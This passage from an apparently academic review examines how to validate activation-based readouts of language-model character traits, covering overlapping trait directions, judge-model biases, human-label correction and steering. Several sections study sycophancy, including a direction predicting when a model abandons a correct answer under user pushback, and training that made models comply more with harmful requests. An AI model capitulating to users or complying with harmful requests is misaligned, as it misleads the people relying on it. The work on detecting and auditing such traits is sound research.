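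The shared change matters when an auditor compares a model before and after training. In later experiments, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples meant to elicit nothing in particular. In Qwen3.5-9B, this training shifted the judge's trait ratings about half as much as training on an unrelated trait typically did. A readout could therefore rise for an untrained trait, and the rise could reflect a real change in behaviour.

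### Good character, shared wording and real covariance

Directions may overlap because they all contain a general contrast between good and bad, because their prompts share wording, or because the traits actually occur together.

The Big Five cosines are consistent with a shared good-or-bad factor, since all ten are positive when neuroticism is reversed so that every trait points toward its socially desirable pole. If directions for sycophancy and cruelty shared such a factor, any bad reply could raise both scores. But the factor can't fully explain the cosines, because conscientiousness and extraversion are both desirable and their cosine is only 0.04. Geng and colleagues also removed the largest component, which resembled intellectual competence, from all their directions. The match with human judgments fell from 0.765 to 0.614, so much of the structure lay outside that component.

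Trait directions can overlap because one language model wrote the prompts for every trait and used similar wording. If its trait-showing prompts always lead to more dramatic replies, every direction will include drama with the same sign. Izawa and colleagues found that the same three attention heads stood out for six different traits, which is consistent with such a shared component. Rebuilding each direction with independently written prompts would help distinguish overlap caused by the original wording, which should shrink, from overlap between the traits themselves, which should remain.

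Some personality traits are correlated in people. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave 94 people a Big Five questionnaire and found correlations of −0.44 between extraversion and neuroticism and 0.39 between conscientiousness and extraversion. They also built behavioural tests for these traits, and argue that when a test for one trait correlates with the questionnaire score for another, some of that correlation reflects the natural covariance of the traits, not a flaw in the test.

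The first human correlation is very close to the cosine of −0.46 in Bhandari and colleagues' table, but the second is far from their cosine of 0.04. Even the close match is only suggestive, because a correlation across people and a cosine between two directions are different quantities.

Readouts also don't need overlapping directions to reflect real covariance between traits. If extraverted replies are usually calm as well, readouts at right angles will still give correlated scores, because the replies combine the two qualities. Overlap causes errors when a reply breaks this pattern. A reply that is both extraverted and nervous would get too low an extraversion score because its neuroticism counts against it, and such cases are the reason to have two readouts.

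Traits may also go together differently in models than in people. Hunter and colleagues used correlations from human psychology to predict how training a model on one trait would change its other traits. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the results. Training models to be cooperative lowered their ratings for agreeableness and made them comply more often with harmful requests, the reverse of what the human data suggested.

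Some effects ran mainly one way. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't capture such a relationship.

### What orthogonalisation removes and what it costs

Orthogonalisation makes two directions perpendicular by subtracting from one the part that lies along the other. If v₁ has length one, the new second direction is

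$$v_2' = v_2 - \langle v_2, v_1 \rangle\, v_1$$

If unit vectors v₁ and v₂ have a cosine of 0.6, removing the v₁ component from v₂ leaves a direction of length 0.8, and movement along v₁ no longer affects its score. But v₁ is unchanged, so moving the activations 5 units along the original v₂ still raises the first readout by 3. The result therefore depends on which trait's direction the analyst leaves unchanged.

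A fairer method keeps both directions and solves for the two movements, a₁ and a₂, that would produce the observed scores s₁ and s₂:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a_1 \\ a_2 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{1-c^2} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -c \\ -c & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} s_1 \\ s_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the opening example, the scores are 3 for carelessness and 5 for nervousness, and the cosine c is 0.6. The formula corrects the scores to 0 and 5, which matches what happened in the example. The correction also makes the scores noisier. If the noise in the activations is equal in every direction, the correction multiplies each score's standard deviation by 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.25 when c is 0.6 and 2.3 when c is 0.9.

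Neither method removes a factor that both directions share. Suppose each direction combines its own trait with an equal amount of general goodness, and the two traits and goodness are all at right angles to each other. The cosine between the directions is then 0.5, and a one-unit rise in goodness adds 0.71 to each score. Orthogonalising the second direction against the first and rescaling it to length one reduces the cosine to zero. But a one-unit rise in goodness still adds 0.41 to the second score, and a one-unit rise in the first trait now lowers that score by 0.41. To remove goodness, the analyst has to estimate its direction separately, for example from replies that differ in general desirability but not in either trait.

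Bhandari and colleagues found that making all their directions orthogonal made steering much weaker. They suggest that some traits share content that the model needs for coherent text, and that removing it pushes activations outside their normal range. They therefore orthogonalised only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Read literally, that rule covers the pair extraversion and openness but misses agreeableness and neuroticism, whose cosine is large but negative.

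*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports better results from training five personality probes in sequence, accounting for how earlier steering has already shifted the activations. The resulting directions are close to orthogonal, and the paper reports independent control of several traits. Finding a direction that works alongside the others may do less damage than removing part of a direction after it has been trained.

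*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used regression to obtain nearly orthogonal directions for the Big Five traits. This may be because a regression on several traits at once can estimate each trait's contribution with the others held constant, whereas a difference of means includes everything that differs between the two groups. The directions also cleanly separated positive from negative adjectives for each trait, but personality cues in a prompt easily overrode their steering effects.

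Bhandari and colleagues describe a loss in steering when directions are orthogonalised. An orthogonalised direction could steer a model less effectively and still rank replies well, so this loss doesn't show whether orthogonalisation harms a readout.

### Steering two traits at once

Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in their audit of Qwen3-8B. They added both directions at layer 20, each at the highest strength, and compared the judge's rating for each trait with the best rating that trait received when steered alone. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points, dominant if one trait scored at least 50 while the other lost more than 20 points, and destructive if both lost more than 20 points.

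The table divides the results by whether the model already showed the traits strongly without steering (natural) or showed them mainly when steered (steerable):

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Only 37% of pairs combined well, which counts against treating trait directions as independently adjustable. Zeng and colleagues emphasise that every destructive pair joins two steerable traits. This pattern is less general than it looks, because the 51 pairs with a natural trait all include at least one of the same three traits. The model also shows those three traits without steering, so failed steering would weaken them less.

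A destructive result can occur because two traits are opposites, so it doesn't necessarily mean that their readouts overlap. The 19 traits include optimistic and somber, for example, and a reply can hardly be strongly optimistic and strongly somber at once. If the directions for these two traits had a cosine of −0.6, each push would cancel 60% of the other, and both ratings should fall.

Some pairs may instead collapse because the combined push is too strong. Two directions of length one with cosine c add up to a vector of length

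$$\lVert v_1 + v_2 \rVert = \sqrt{2 + 2c}$$

Adding two trait directions of length 1 gives a vector of length 1.41 if they are at right angles and 1.79 if their cosine is 0.6. Steering with a vector that long could damage the text and lower both ratings, whatever the traits are. Steering with one trait direction plus a random direction of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from the vector's length alone.

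### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists have a standard way to test whether measures of related traits can be told apart. Campbell and Fiske proposed it in 1959 as the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher measures several traits, each with several methods, and correlates every measure with every other. Here is an invented example with two traits, each measured by a readout and by human raters:

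| | Readout: sycophancy | Readout: politeness | Raters: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout: politeness | 0.65 | | |
| Raters: sycophancy | **0.50** | 0.35 | |
| Raters: politeness | 0.40 | **0.55** | 0.30 |

The bold values are correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait, and they must meet three criteria. They must be clearly above zero, which both are if the sample is large enough. They must exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and both exceed those values of 0.40 and 0.35. They must also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The readouts fail this last criterion because they correlate with each other at 0.65, more than either correlates with the human ratings of its own trait.

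Overlapping directions make this last criterion hard to meet. In the simple case where the correlation between two readouts equals the cosine between their directions, if the cosine is 0.6, each readout has to correlate above 0.6 with human ratings of its trait to pass.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied the three criteria to simulated users, which are language models told to act as particular people. Each simulated user filled in a questionnaire, chose between actions in everyday scenarios and wrote open-ended answers that a judge model rated. All three methods measured the same six narrow traits. The main analysis used 75 well-known real and fictional people, four models and five ways of describing each person to the model, with 360 tests in total.

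The correlation between different methods of measuring the same trait was significantly above zero in 99% of tests. It was higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods in 79% of tests, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. All three criteria were met in 68%. Checking only for agreement between methods would have passed nearly every measure, including almost a third that failed to separate the traits.

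The failures were concentrated in a few traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met every criterion in every test, but creative imagination met the second criterion in only 33% of its tests and the third in 18%. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity are the only two of the six traits that belong to the same Big Five trait, openness. They were also the hardest to separate when Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on personas drawn from two collections of real chats, where the overall pass rates were 75% and 63%. The traits that these methods confuse seem to be those that are close in meaning.

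These scores come from what the models wrote or chose, not from their activations, so the pass rates can't be applied to trait readouts. The pass rates may also be too high, because the same model produced the answers for all three methods, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out a shared response style. A matrix for readouts would have a similar weakness if the readout and the raters scored the same replies, because any feature of a reply that affected both scores would look like agreement about the trait.

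## What scores from a judge model can validate

The multitrait-multimethod matrix is useful only if its methods have different errors. Most studies of trait readouts check them against ratings from a judge model, and often use the same judge to help build the readouts, so the judge's errors can affect both the readouts and the ratings.

### Where one judge enters a study

A judge model's scores can be used to filter the replies that build the direction, to choose the layer, and to measure the behaviour that the readout has to predict. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini both to filter replies and to measure the effect of the resulting directions. *PERSONA* used the same judge to help choose the layer. It steered Qwen2.5-7B at five layers and picked layer 20, where GPT-4.1-mini's trait ratings averaged 71.4, compared with 56.9 at the next-best layer. GPT-4.1-mini then rated how well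 steering at that layer worked, and how the steered model behaved in scenarios adapted from a personality questionnaire.

A judge has even more influence when its verdicts define the two groups. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ask whether activations show that a model is about to drop a correct answer because the user objects, a form of sycophancy. Claude Haiku 4.5 judges whether the model gave in. The direction is the difference in activations between episodes where the model was judged to give in and those where it was judged to hold firm, and the AUROC measures how well this direction predicts the same judge's verdicts.

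The readout comes from the last token of the prompt, just after the user's objection. Suppose the judge wrongly labels more responses as giving in after a plain objection than after an appeal to what the user's friends think. A direction that only distinguishes these two kinds of objection would then predict the judge's labels better than chance, even if the model gave in equally often after both.

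The judge's errors may depend on the kind of objection. In 200 episodes that one of the researchers regraded, the judge had counted a net five more surrenders than the researcher after plain objections and a net four fewer after appeals to other people's opinions, but these differences are too small to establish a pattern. Aamir and Bin Adil also built separate directions within each kind of objection, and the cosines between them were all positive, which an error that depends only on the kind of objection can't explain.

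### A readout that measures only tone

A simple example shows how much a judge's error can hide. Let T be the strength of a trait in a reply and W the warmth of its tone. The two are independent and both have a variance of 1. The judge mistakes warmth for the trait, so its score is J = T + W. The readout R tracks tone alone, so R = W. Its correlation with the judge is

$$\operatorname{corr}(R,J) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(W,\,T+W)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(W)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(T+W)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

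Its correlation with the trait is 0. A correlation of 0.71 would look like strong evidence in most validation studies, although this readout contains no information about the trait. Other readouts compare with it as follows:

| Readout tracks | Correlation with judge | Correlation with trait |
|---|---|---|
| Tone only | 0.71 | 0 |
| Trait only | 0.71 | 1 |
| Both equally | 1 | 0.71 |

The judge's scores agree equally well with the perfect readout and the worthless one, and better with a mixture of the two. An analyst who chose the readout that best agreed with the judge would therefore reject the perfect one. Choosing the layer where steering raises the judge's score most has a similar weakness, because an increase in warmth raises the score as much as an increase in the trait.

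The filter can also add tone to the direction. If T and W are normally distributed, replies that score 2 points above average on J are, on average, 1 point above average on both the trait and warmth. So sorting replies by the judge's score alone would produce two groups that differ as much in tone as in the trait.

In practice, the wrappers sort most of the texts, which limits the effect of the judge's errors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and got nearly the same directions. For evil, the cosine between the two judges' directions was 0.994 for descriptions, 0.983 for stories and 0.928 for dialogues. The share of pairs that passed the original filter was also highest for descriptions and lowest for dialogues. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but we expect a filter to matter more when it discards more pairs.

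Replacing the judge had a larger effect on the measured behaviour. With GPT-4.1-mini, the direction built from stories steered dialogues toward evil more strongly than the direction built from dialogues. With DeepSeek as both filter and judge, the dialogue direction steered more strongly, averaging 47.8 against 33.9 for the story direction. Scores varied widely between replies, so part of this reversal may be chance.

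### How well judges agree with people

Comparing the judge's verdicts with people's is the most direct way to look for such errors. For the 200 episodes that Aamir and Bin Adil regraded, the judge and the human each chose one of four verdicts: correct final answer, incorrect final answer, answer withdrawn without a replacement, or unclear reply.

| Judge's verdict | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Human: withdrawn | Human: unclear |
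|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 14 | 63 | 2 | 1 |
| Withdrawn | 1 | 2 | 26 | 0 |
| Unclear | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

They agreed on 162 episodes, or 81%. Some of that agreement would occur even if both chose at random but kept their usual mix of verdicts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The judge gave the verdict "correct" 79 times and the human 92 times, so by chance they would both give it in 79/200 × 92/200, or about 18%, of episodes. Adding the corresponding products for the other verdicts gives a p_e of 0.351, and kappa is (0.810 − 0.351) / (1 − 0.351), or 0.707. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

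Aamir and Bin Adil had set a minimum kappa of 0.70 in advance, so the judge only just passed. This kappa has a standard error of about 0.04 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.79, so another sample of 200 could easily have fallen below that minimum. The human rater was an author who knew the hypotheses. All the episodes came from two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, whereas the main findings concern models with at least 7 billion.

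Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. Klein had two judge models decide whether edited texts were acceptable. For the biographies with swapped gender, the judges accepted 94% and 96% of the edits and agreed about 96% of the time. But chance alone would produce about 90% agreement, so kappa was only 0.55, the highest value in the study. The lowest, 0.06, was for biographies with neutral words replaced by synonyms. One judge accepted 60% of those edits and the other accepted 97%.

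Two judges can have low agreement even when one of them is accurate. Klein compared both judges with the majority vote of crowd workers on whether the opinion of the food or service had stayed the same in 529 pairs of restaurant reviews. The judge gpt-oss-120b matched the majority in 92% of cases, about as often as a single worker matched the other four, and Qwen3-32B matched it in 77% to 84%. Requiring both judges to accept an edit raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94% but rejected half of the correct ones.

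Judge models also appear to agree well with people about character traits. Geng and colleagues asked four people which end of a trait each of 100 replies expressed. The judge agreed with them 73% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (76%). Moskvoretskii and colleagues report 91% agreement between their judge and human raters, but the raters compared pairs in which the judge had scored one reply below 20 and the other above 70. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge scores replies near 50, the filter's cutoff.

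*PERSONA* addresses what it calls "evaluation circularity" with a larger comparison. Three experts rated 200 replies without knowing how strongly the model had been steered, and their average rating correlated with GPT-4.1-mini's at 0.88 to 0.94 for each trait. This is good evidence that the judge recognises large changes in personality. But each correlation covers only 20 replies, produced at four different steering strengths. If steering strength explained 90% of the variance in each set of ratings and the remaining variance was unrelated, the correlation would still be about 0.90. An auditor who needs to rank ordinary replies would want the correlation among replies at the same strength.

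### Why a second judge may not help

*PERSONA* also had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat the ratings for ten traits at four steering strengths. For each of the 40 combinations, the three judges' average ratings differed by at most 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. The main findings therefore don't depend on one company's model. But judges can give similar averages while disagreeing about individual replies. A change as large as the one for carelessness, where the rating rose from 2.8 to 83.8, would also be hard for any judge to miss.

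Zeng and colleagues checked gpt-oss-20b, which rated all 53 traits in their audit, against GPT-4.1-mini on three of them: evil, hallucination and sycophancy. Both judges scored the same replies from Qwen2.5-7B, so neither was grading itself. The researchers describe the resulting curves as qualitatively similar but give no coefficient. They trust GPT-4.1-mini partly because the original persona-vector researchers had compared it with people, but agreement weakens along such a chain. If two judges correlate at 0.9, and one of them correlates at 0.9 with people, the other's correlation with people could be as low as

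$$0.9 \times 0.9 - \sqrt{(1-0.9^2)(1-0.9^2)} = 0.62$$

Even perfect agreement between judges can't rule out a bias that they share. Suppose the trait T and the tone W are independent, each with variance 1. If two judges both score T + W, each with independent noise of variance 0.2, their scores correlate at 2/2.2, or 0.91. Two judges that score T alone, with independent noise of variance 0.1, also correlate at 1/1.1, or 0.91, even though tone accounts for half of the variance that the first pair shares. Averaging scores from more judges like the first pair would reduce the noise but not the effect of tone.

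Judge models have shown a shared bias in essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared 11 judge models with trained human raters on four sets of English essays. Every judge was harsher than the human raters on every set, by 1% to 42% of the scale, while the two human raters differed by about 1%. Adding more of these judges would have made the scores look more certain without correcting their harshness.

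Trait judges may similarly share a bias because they learn from much of the same text. If flattery usually sounds warm in that text, several judges could treat warmth as a sign of sycophancy. The model under study may have learned the same association, and its readout would then respond to warmth too. The comparisons between judges above don't test for this.

### Length, style and halo effects

Most research on judge bias concerns ratings of quality, not traits. It shows that biases differ between judges, so an analyst can't assume a direction and correct for it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three models preferred answers with added filler, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while a Claude model preferred the shorter answers (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). All of them usually preferred the longer answer when it was more complete, as they should. *Teaching and Evaluating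 LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between an answer's length and its score.

A judge's preference for long replies matters for trait readouts because length can also affect the average or maximum projection. If long replies score higher on both the readout and the judge's rating, the two will correlate even if neither measures the trait. Tone could cause the same problem. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident language, even in wrong answers, among the documented biases of judges. A judge with this bias might score assertive wording as evidence of an assertive character.

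A halo effect occurs when a general impression of something influences ratings of its separate qualities. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had a language model assess business models and added a line saying who backed each one. Naming a famous investor or entrepreneur shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points. A halo effect could also lead a judge model to rate a likeable reply as more honest and less sycophantic than it is, and could inflate the correlations between traits in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

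Rating each quality in a separate call reduces the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls as its main method for this reason, and Sunkavalli found that they cut the median halo in essay scores from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls can't remove all of the halo, because the judge still sees the same likeable reply in each one. Sunkavalli also found no credible evidence that judge models show more halo than trained people do.

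Random error in a judge's scores is less dangerous than bias, since it usually lowers a readout's correlation with the judge. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate the same responses ten times and found that at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. Averaging repeated ratings reduces this error, but as Sunkavalli notes, it makes a biased score more stable without making it more accurate.

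A judge's harshness alone can't make a readout look valid, because adding a constant to every rating doesn't affect a correlation. Sunkavalli's 12 judges differed by up to 219 points in average harshness on essays scored from 0 to 1,000, yet their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. But harshness does change which replies pass a filter with a fixed threshold of 50. It can also create false trends when the judge is updated. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores for the same essays by 133 points, so an auditor who updates the judge while tracking a model's character over several months could mistake a change in the judge for a change in the model.

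Analysts can look for particular biases by planting errors, as Klein did. For each kind of error, Klein took 50 edits of Amazon reviews that both judges had accepted, planted the error in each one and asked the judges again. The table shows how often they still accepted the edit:

| Planted error | Qwen3.8-27B | gpt-oss-120b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion reversed | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18% | 68% | 16% |
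| Words garbled | 12% | 32% | 10% |
| Minor fact changed | 76% | 88% | 70% |

The result in the last row is less serious than it looks, because Klein's rules tolerate minor changes in meaning. The second row is more worrying for trait ratings, which are supposed to measure strength. One judge reliably detected a reversed opinion but usually missed a change in its strength. The equivalent test for a sycophancy judge would be to rewrite replies to sound warmer without making them more sycophantic, and check whether the ratings rise.

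### Correcting a judge with human labels

Judges remain attractive because people can't rate everything. Sunkavalli collected over 100,000 scores, and Zeng and colleagues needed ratings for 53 traits at several layers and steering strengths. Statisticians have developed a compromise called prediction-powered inference, in which a judge rates a large sample and people also rate a small part of the material. The human ratings show how far off the judge is on average, and the analyst subtracts that error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

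$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j - Y_j\big)$$

where Ŷ is the judge's label, Y is the human label, n is the number of replies that only the judge rated and m is the number that both rated. Suppose the judge calls 40% of 1,000 replies sycophantic. On another 100 replies, it says 42% and people say 30%. The corrected rate is 40 − 12 = 28%. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, extra judge ratings then make the estimate more precise without adding new bias.

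The gain in precision can be small. If the judge and the people disagree on 18 of the 100 replies in this example, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the 100 human labels alone. If they disagree on only five replies, four of them false alarms, the standard error falls to about 2.7. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected estimate can have lower variance than human evaluation alone when the judge is accurate enough.

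The same idea can correct the evidence for a readout. If H is the human rating, then

$$\operatorname{cov}(R,H) = \operatorname{cov}(R,J) - \operatorname{cov}(R,\,J-H)$$

The analyst estimates the first term on the right from many judge ratings and the second from the replies that people have also rated. In the tone example, cov(R, J) is 1. If people rate the trait correctly, J − H equals W, so the second term is also 1. The corrected covariance is therefore 0, and the readout no longer appears valid.

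Comparing the readout directly with 100 human ratings would be enough to find an error this large. The standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.1, small enough to easily distinguish 0 from 0.71. Distinguishing correlations of 0.6 and 0.7 would take more ratings, and an accurate judge could help with that.

Very small samples of human labels are risky. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labelled items. In its simulations, false positives stayed at the intended rate even when several judge biases occurred together, but it also cites work in which the correction did worse than ordinary methods with very few labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the labelled items must represent the rest. Labels on replies about recipes, for instance, may not reveal an error that appears only in conversations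 about grief. The paper also warns that statistical diagnostics can't fully make up for a poor judge.

Correcting the average also leaves errors on individual replies. In Sunkavalli's study, correcting the judges with 30 human-scored essays reduced their typical error from 191 points to 162, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. This removed the judges' overall harshness, but their scores still differed from the human scores on particular essays. The correction can only bring a judge into line with its human raters, so if they also mistake warmth for sycophancy, the error will remain.

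### Choices and actions as evidence

Forced-choice tests don't need a judge for scoring. In the two-option scenarios of Liu and colleagues, only the chosen option counts, so a warm or confident explanation doesn't raise the score. But a language model wrote the options, and they may represent the trait too narrowly. The choice also doesn't show the motive, as in the grocery scenario.

Observed actions can be more convincing than a judge's scores when the trait has clear consequences. The reward tasks that Kocielnik and colleagues used record how much risk a model takes, without a judge deciding whether it sounds bold. Steering left the models' choices unchanged, and ratings of how bold their replies sounded might not have shown this.

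Even simple actions can need interpretation. Aamir and Bin Adil used factual questions with known answers, so a program could have searched each reply for the correct words. They used a judge instead because a reply can mention the correct answer while committing to another. A word search passed 381 of Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, and the judge accepted 345 of those. Many apparent withdrawals were also something else, such as a model responding to an objection about its friends by explaining that it has none. The actions can also be unstable. Running a model with less precise arithmetic changed about one verdict in ten.

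Geng and colleagues kept the judge out of the final comparison in another way. They used a judge to filter the replies that built their directions, but their standard came from millions of human ratings of fictional characters. These ratings were very consistent, as trait relationships calculated from random halves of the rating sessions correlated at 0.998. An error in the judge could still distort the directions but not the human ratings, so it couldn't create agreement by itself.

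Traits such as humour have no obvious choice or action to record, so someone still has to read the replies. It is practical to have a judge model build and filter the contrast set, and to have people who haven't seen the scores from the judge or the readout rate the replies used for the final test.

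## Whether successful steering shows that a readout is valid

Many researchers support a readout by steering with its direction and checking whether the replies show more of the trait. If the replies do, they conclude that the direction must represent the trait, so projecting onto it must measure the trait.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe can be highly accurate because it detects something that merely accompanies its target, and that later layers may never use what it detects. Steering can address the second concern. If steering along the probe's direction changes the replies and steering equally far in random directions doesn't, later layers do respond to the probe's direction.

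But steering and reading ask different things of a direction. Steering depends on what happens when an activation moves along it, while reading depends on how far ordinary activations already lie along it, for whatever reason. Suppose a model's sycophancy depends only on the first number in its activation, x₁, and the second number, x₂, reflects formality. A contrast set that mixes the two gives the direction (1, 1). Adding this direction raises x₁ by 1, so it makes the model exactly as sycophantic as adding (1, 0) would. The readout, however, is x₁ + x₂. If the two numbers vary independently with variances of 1 and 9, its correlation with sycophancy is

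$$\operatorname{corr}(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+9}} \approx 0.32$$

The direction steers perfectly well, yet its readout explains only 10% of the variance in sycophancy.

Only a change in the model's output counts as evidence from steering. A rise in the score does not, because adding αv to an activation raises its projection onto v by α‖v‖² at that layer, whatever v represents.

### Many directions can have the same effect

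Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general form of this problem. They argue that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning that observing their effects can't single out one correct vector. For a small push of strength α along v at layer ℓ, the model's output scores for the next token are approximately

$$o(h_\ell + \alpha v) \approx o(h_\ell) + \alpha J_\ell v$$

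where J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. If some direction v₀ has no effect on the output, then Jv₀ = 0 and J(v + v₀) = Jv. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v therefore gives another vector with the same steering effect, and there are infinitely many of these.

The readouts from these vectors can still differ:

$$\langle h,\, v + v_0 \rangle = \langle h, v \rangle + \langle h, v_0 \rangle$$

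If the last term varies with topic, for example, two vectors that steer identically will rank the same replies differently.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the later layers respond smoothly enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts vary enough for different levels of the trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that steering at the chosen layer has some effect on the output. These assumptions are mild, but they don't guarantee that a direction with no effect exists. A typical model has about 50,000 output scores and only 4,000 numbers in an activation, so every direction could in principle affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that outputs vary in far fewer ways than this, but they did not measure the Jacobian. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may matter on another. Even if every direction has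 some effect, one that barely affects the trait but varies widely between texts, like formality in the example above, is enough to distort a readout.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiment is less convincing than their mathematics. They built directions for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, added random components at right angles to them, and steered with both versions. The trait scores of the resulting texts differed by an average of 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama, which is negligible. But steering with the random components alone produced trait scores 96% to 101% as high as steering with the trait directions. A simpler explanation is that none of the vectors changed the text much, although Venkatesh and Kurapath take this result as further evidence of equivalence. They tabulate no unsteered scores that would rule out the simpler explanation.

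Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide better evidence. Their three directions for evil all steered model outputs toward evil despite their low cosine similarities, while random directions had almost no effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also list four conditions that could narrow the choice of vector or settle it:

| Condition | What it requires | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Traits vary independently, and at most one has a normal distribution | Related traits, such as formality and politeness, often occur together |
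| Sparsity | The true vector has few non-zero numbers, and the measured outputs can tell such vectors apart | Researchers usually have to choose prompts specially to meet the second requirement |
| Several environments | The trait's effect stays the same while misleading correlations change | It finds a stable direction, which may not be unique |
| Consistency across layers | The vector at one layer predicts the vector at the next | It rules out some candidates but may leave several |

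They did not test any of these experimentally. Using several environments seems the most practical for trait readouts. In their example, formality goes with jargon in academic writing, a professional tone in business and precise wording in law, so what the directions from all three have in common should be closer to formality itself. This method can't remove a feature that accompanies the trait in every environment, such as warmth if sycophantic replies are always warmer.

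### The best direction for reading may steer badly

Even if researchers could identify the best steering direction, another might read the concept better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their main concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, which are not character traits. They tested a range of directions given by

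$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the formula gives the difference of means. When λ is small, it gives less weight to directions along which texts in the same class vary widely. In the formality example, setting λ to 0 turns (1, 1) into (1, 1/9), which raises the readout's correlation with sycophancy from 0.32 to 0.95.

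Sadeghi and Becker compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that a direction could not appear to steer better just by disturbing the model more. The directions that read best had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means had 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means. In 59 of the 60 combinations of ten layers, three models and two concepts, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best reading direction was. For truthfulness, the best reading direction steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means. For sentiment, it steered about as well, so how much is lost by using one direction for both purposes depends on the concept.

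Most trait readouts use the difference of means, so a direction built for reading might separate the same texts much better. Better separation wouldn't guarantee validity, because the new direction may rely on other features that go with the concept in the data. Klein's comparison gives some reason for optimism, since logistic regression, which also accounts for variation within classes, picked up less of the overlap between opinions of food and service.

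A direction can affect a model's behaviour and still get much of its score from components that hardly affect that behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth direction that earlier work had causally linked to a model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction into features in Gemma 2 9B, then ranked the features separately by their alignment with the direction and by their influence on whether the model answered "True" or "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

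Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for alignment flipped 6%, although it changed the readout about five times as much. The comparison favours the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Most flips went from "True" to "False", so removing the features made the model answer "True" less often rather than making it more honest.

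### Removing a direction instead of adding it

Ablation, which removes a direction from the activations, is a closer test of a readout. Steering may push activations to places they never reach on their own, whereas ablation removes exactly the component that the readout measures. If v̂ is the direction rescaled to length one, the new activation is

$$h' = h - \langle h, \hat v \rangle\, \hat v$$

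and its readout is 0 for every text. If the model was using this component, its behaviour should change.

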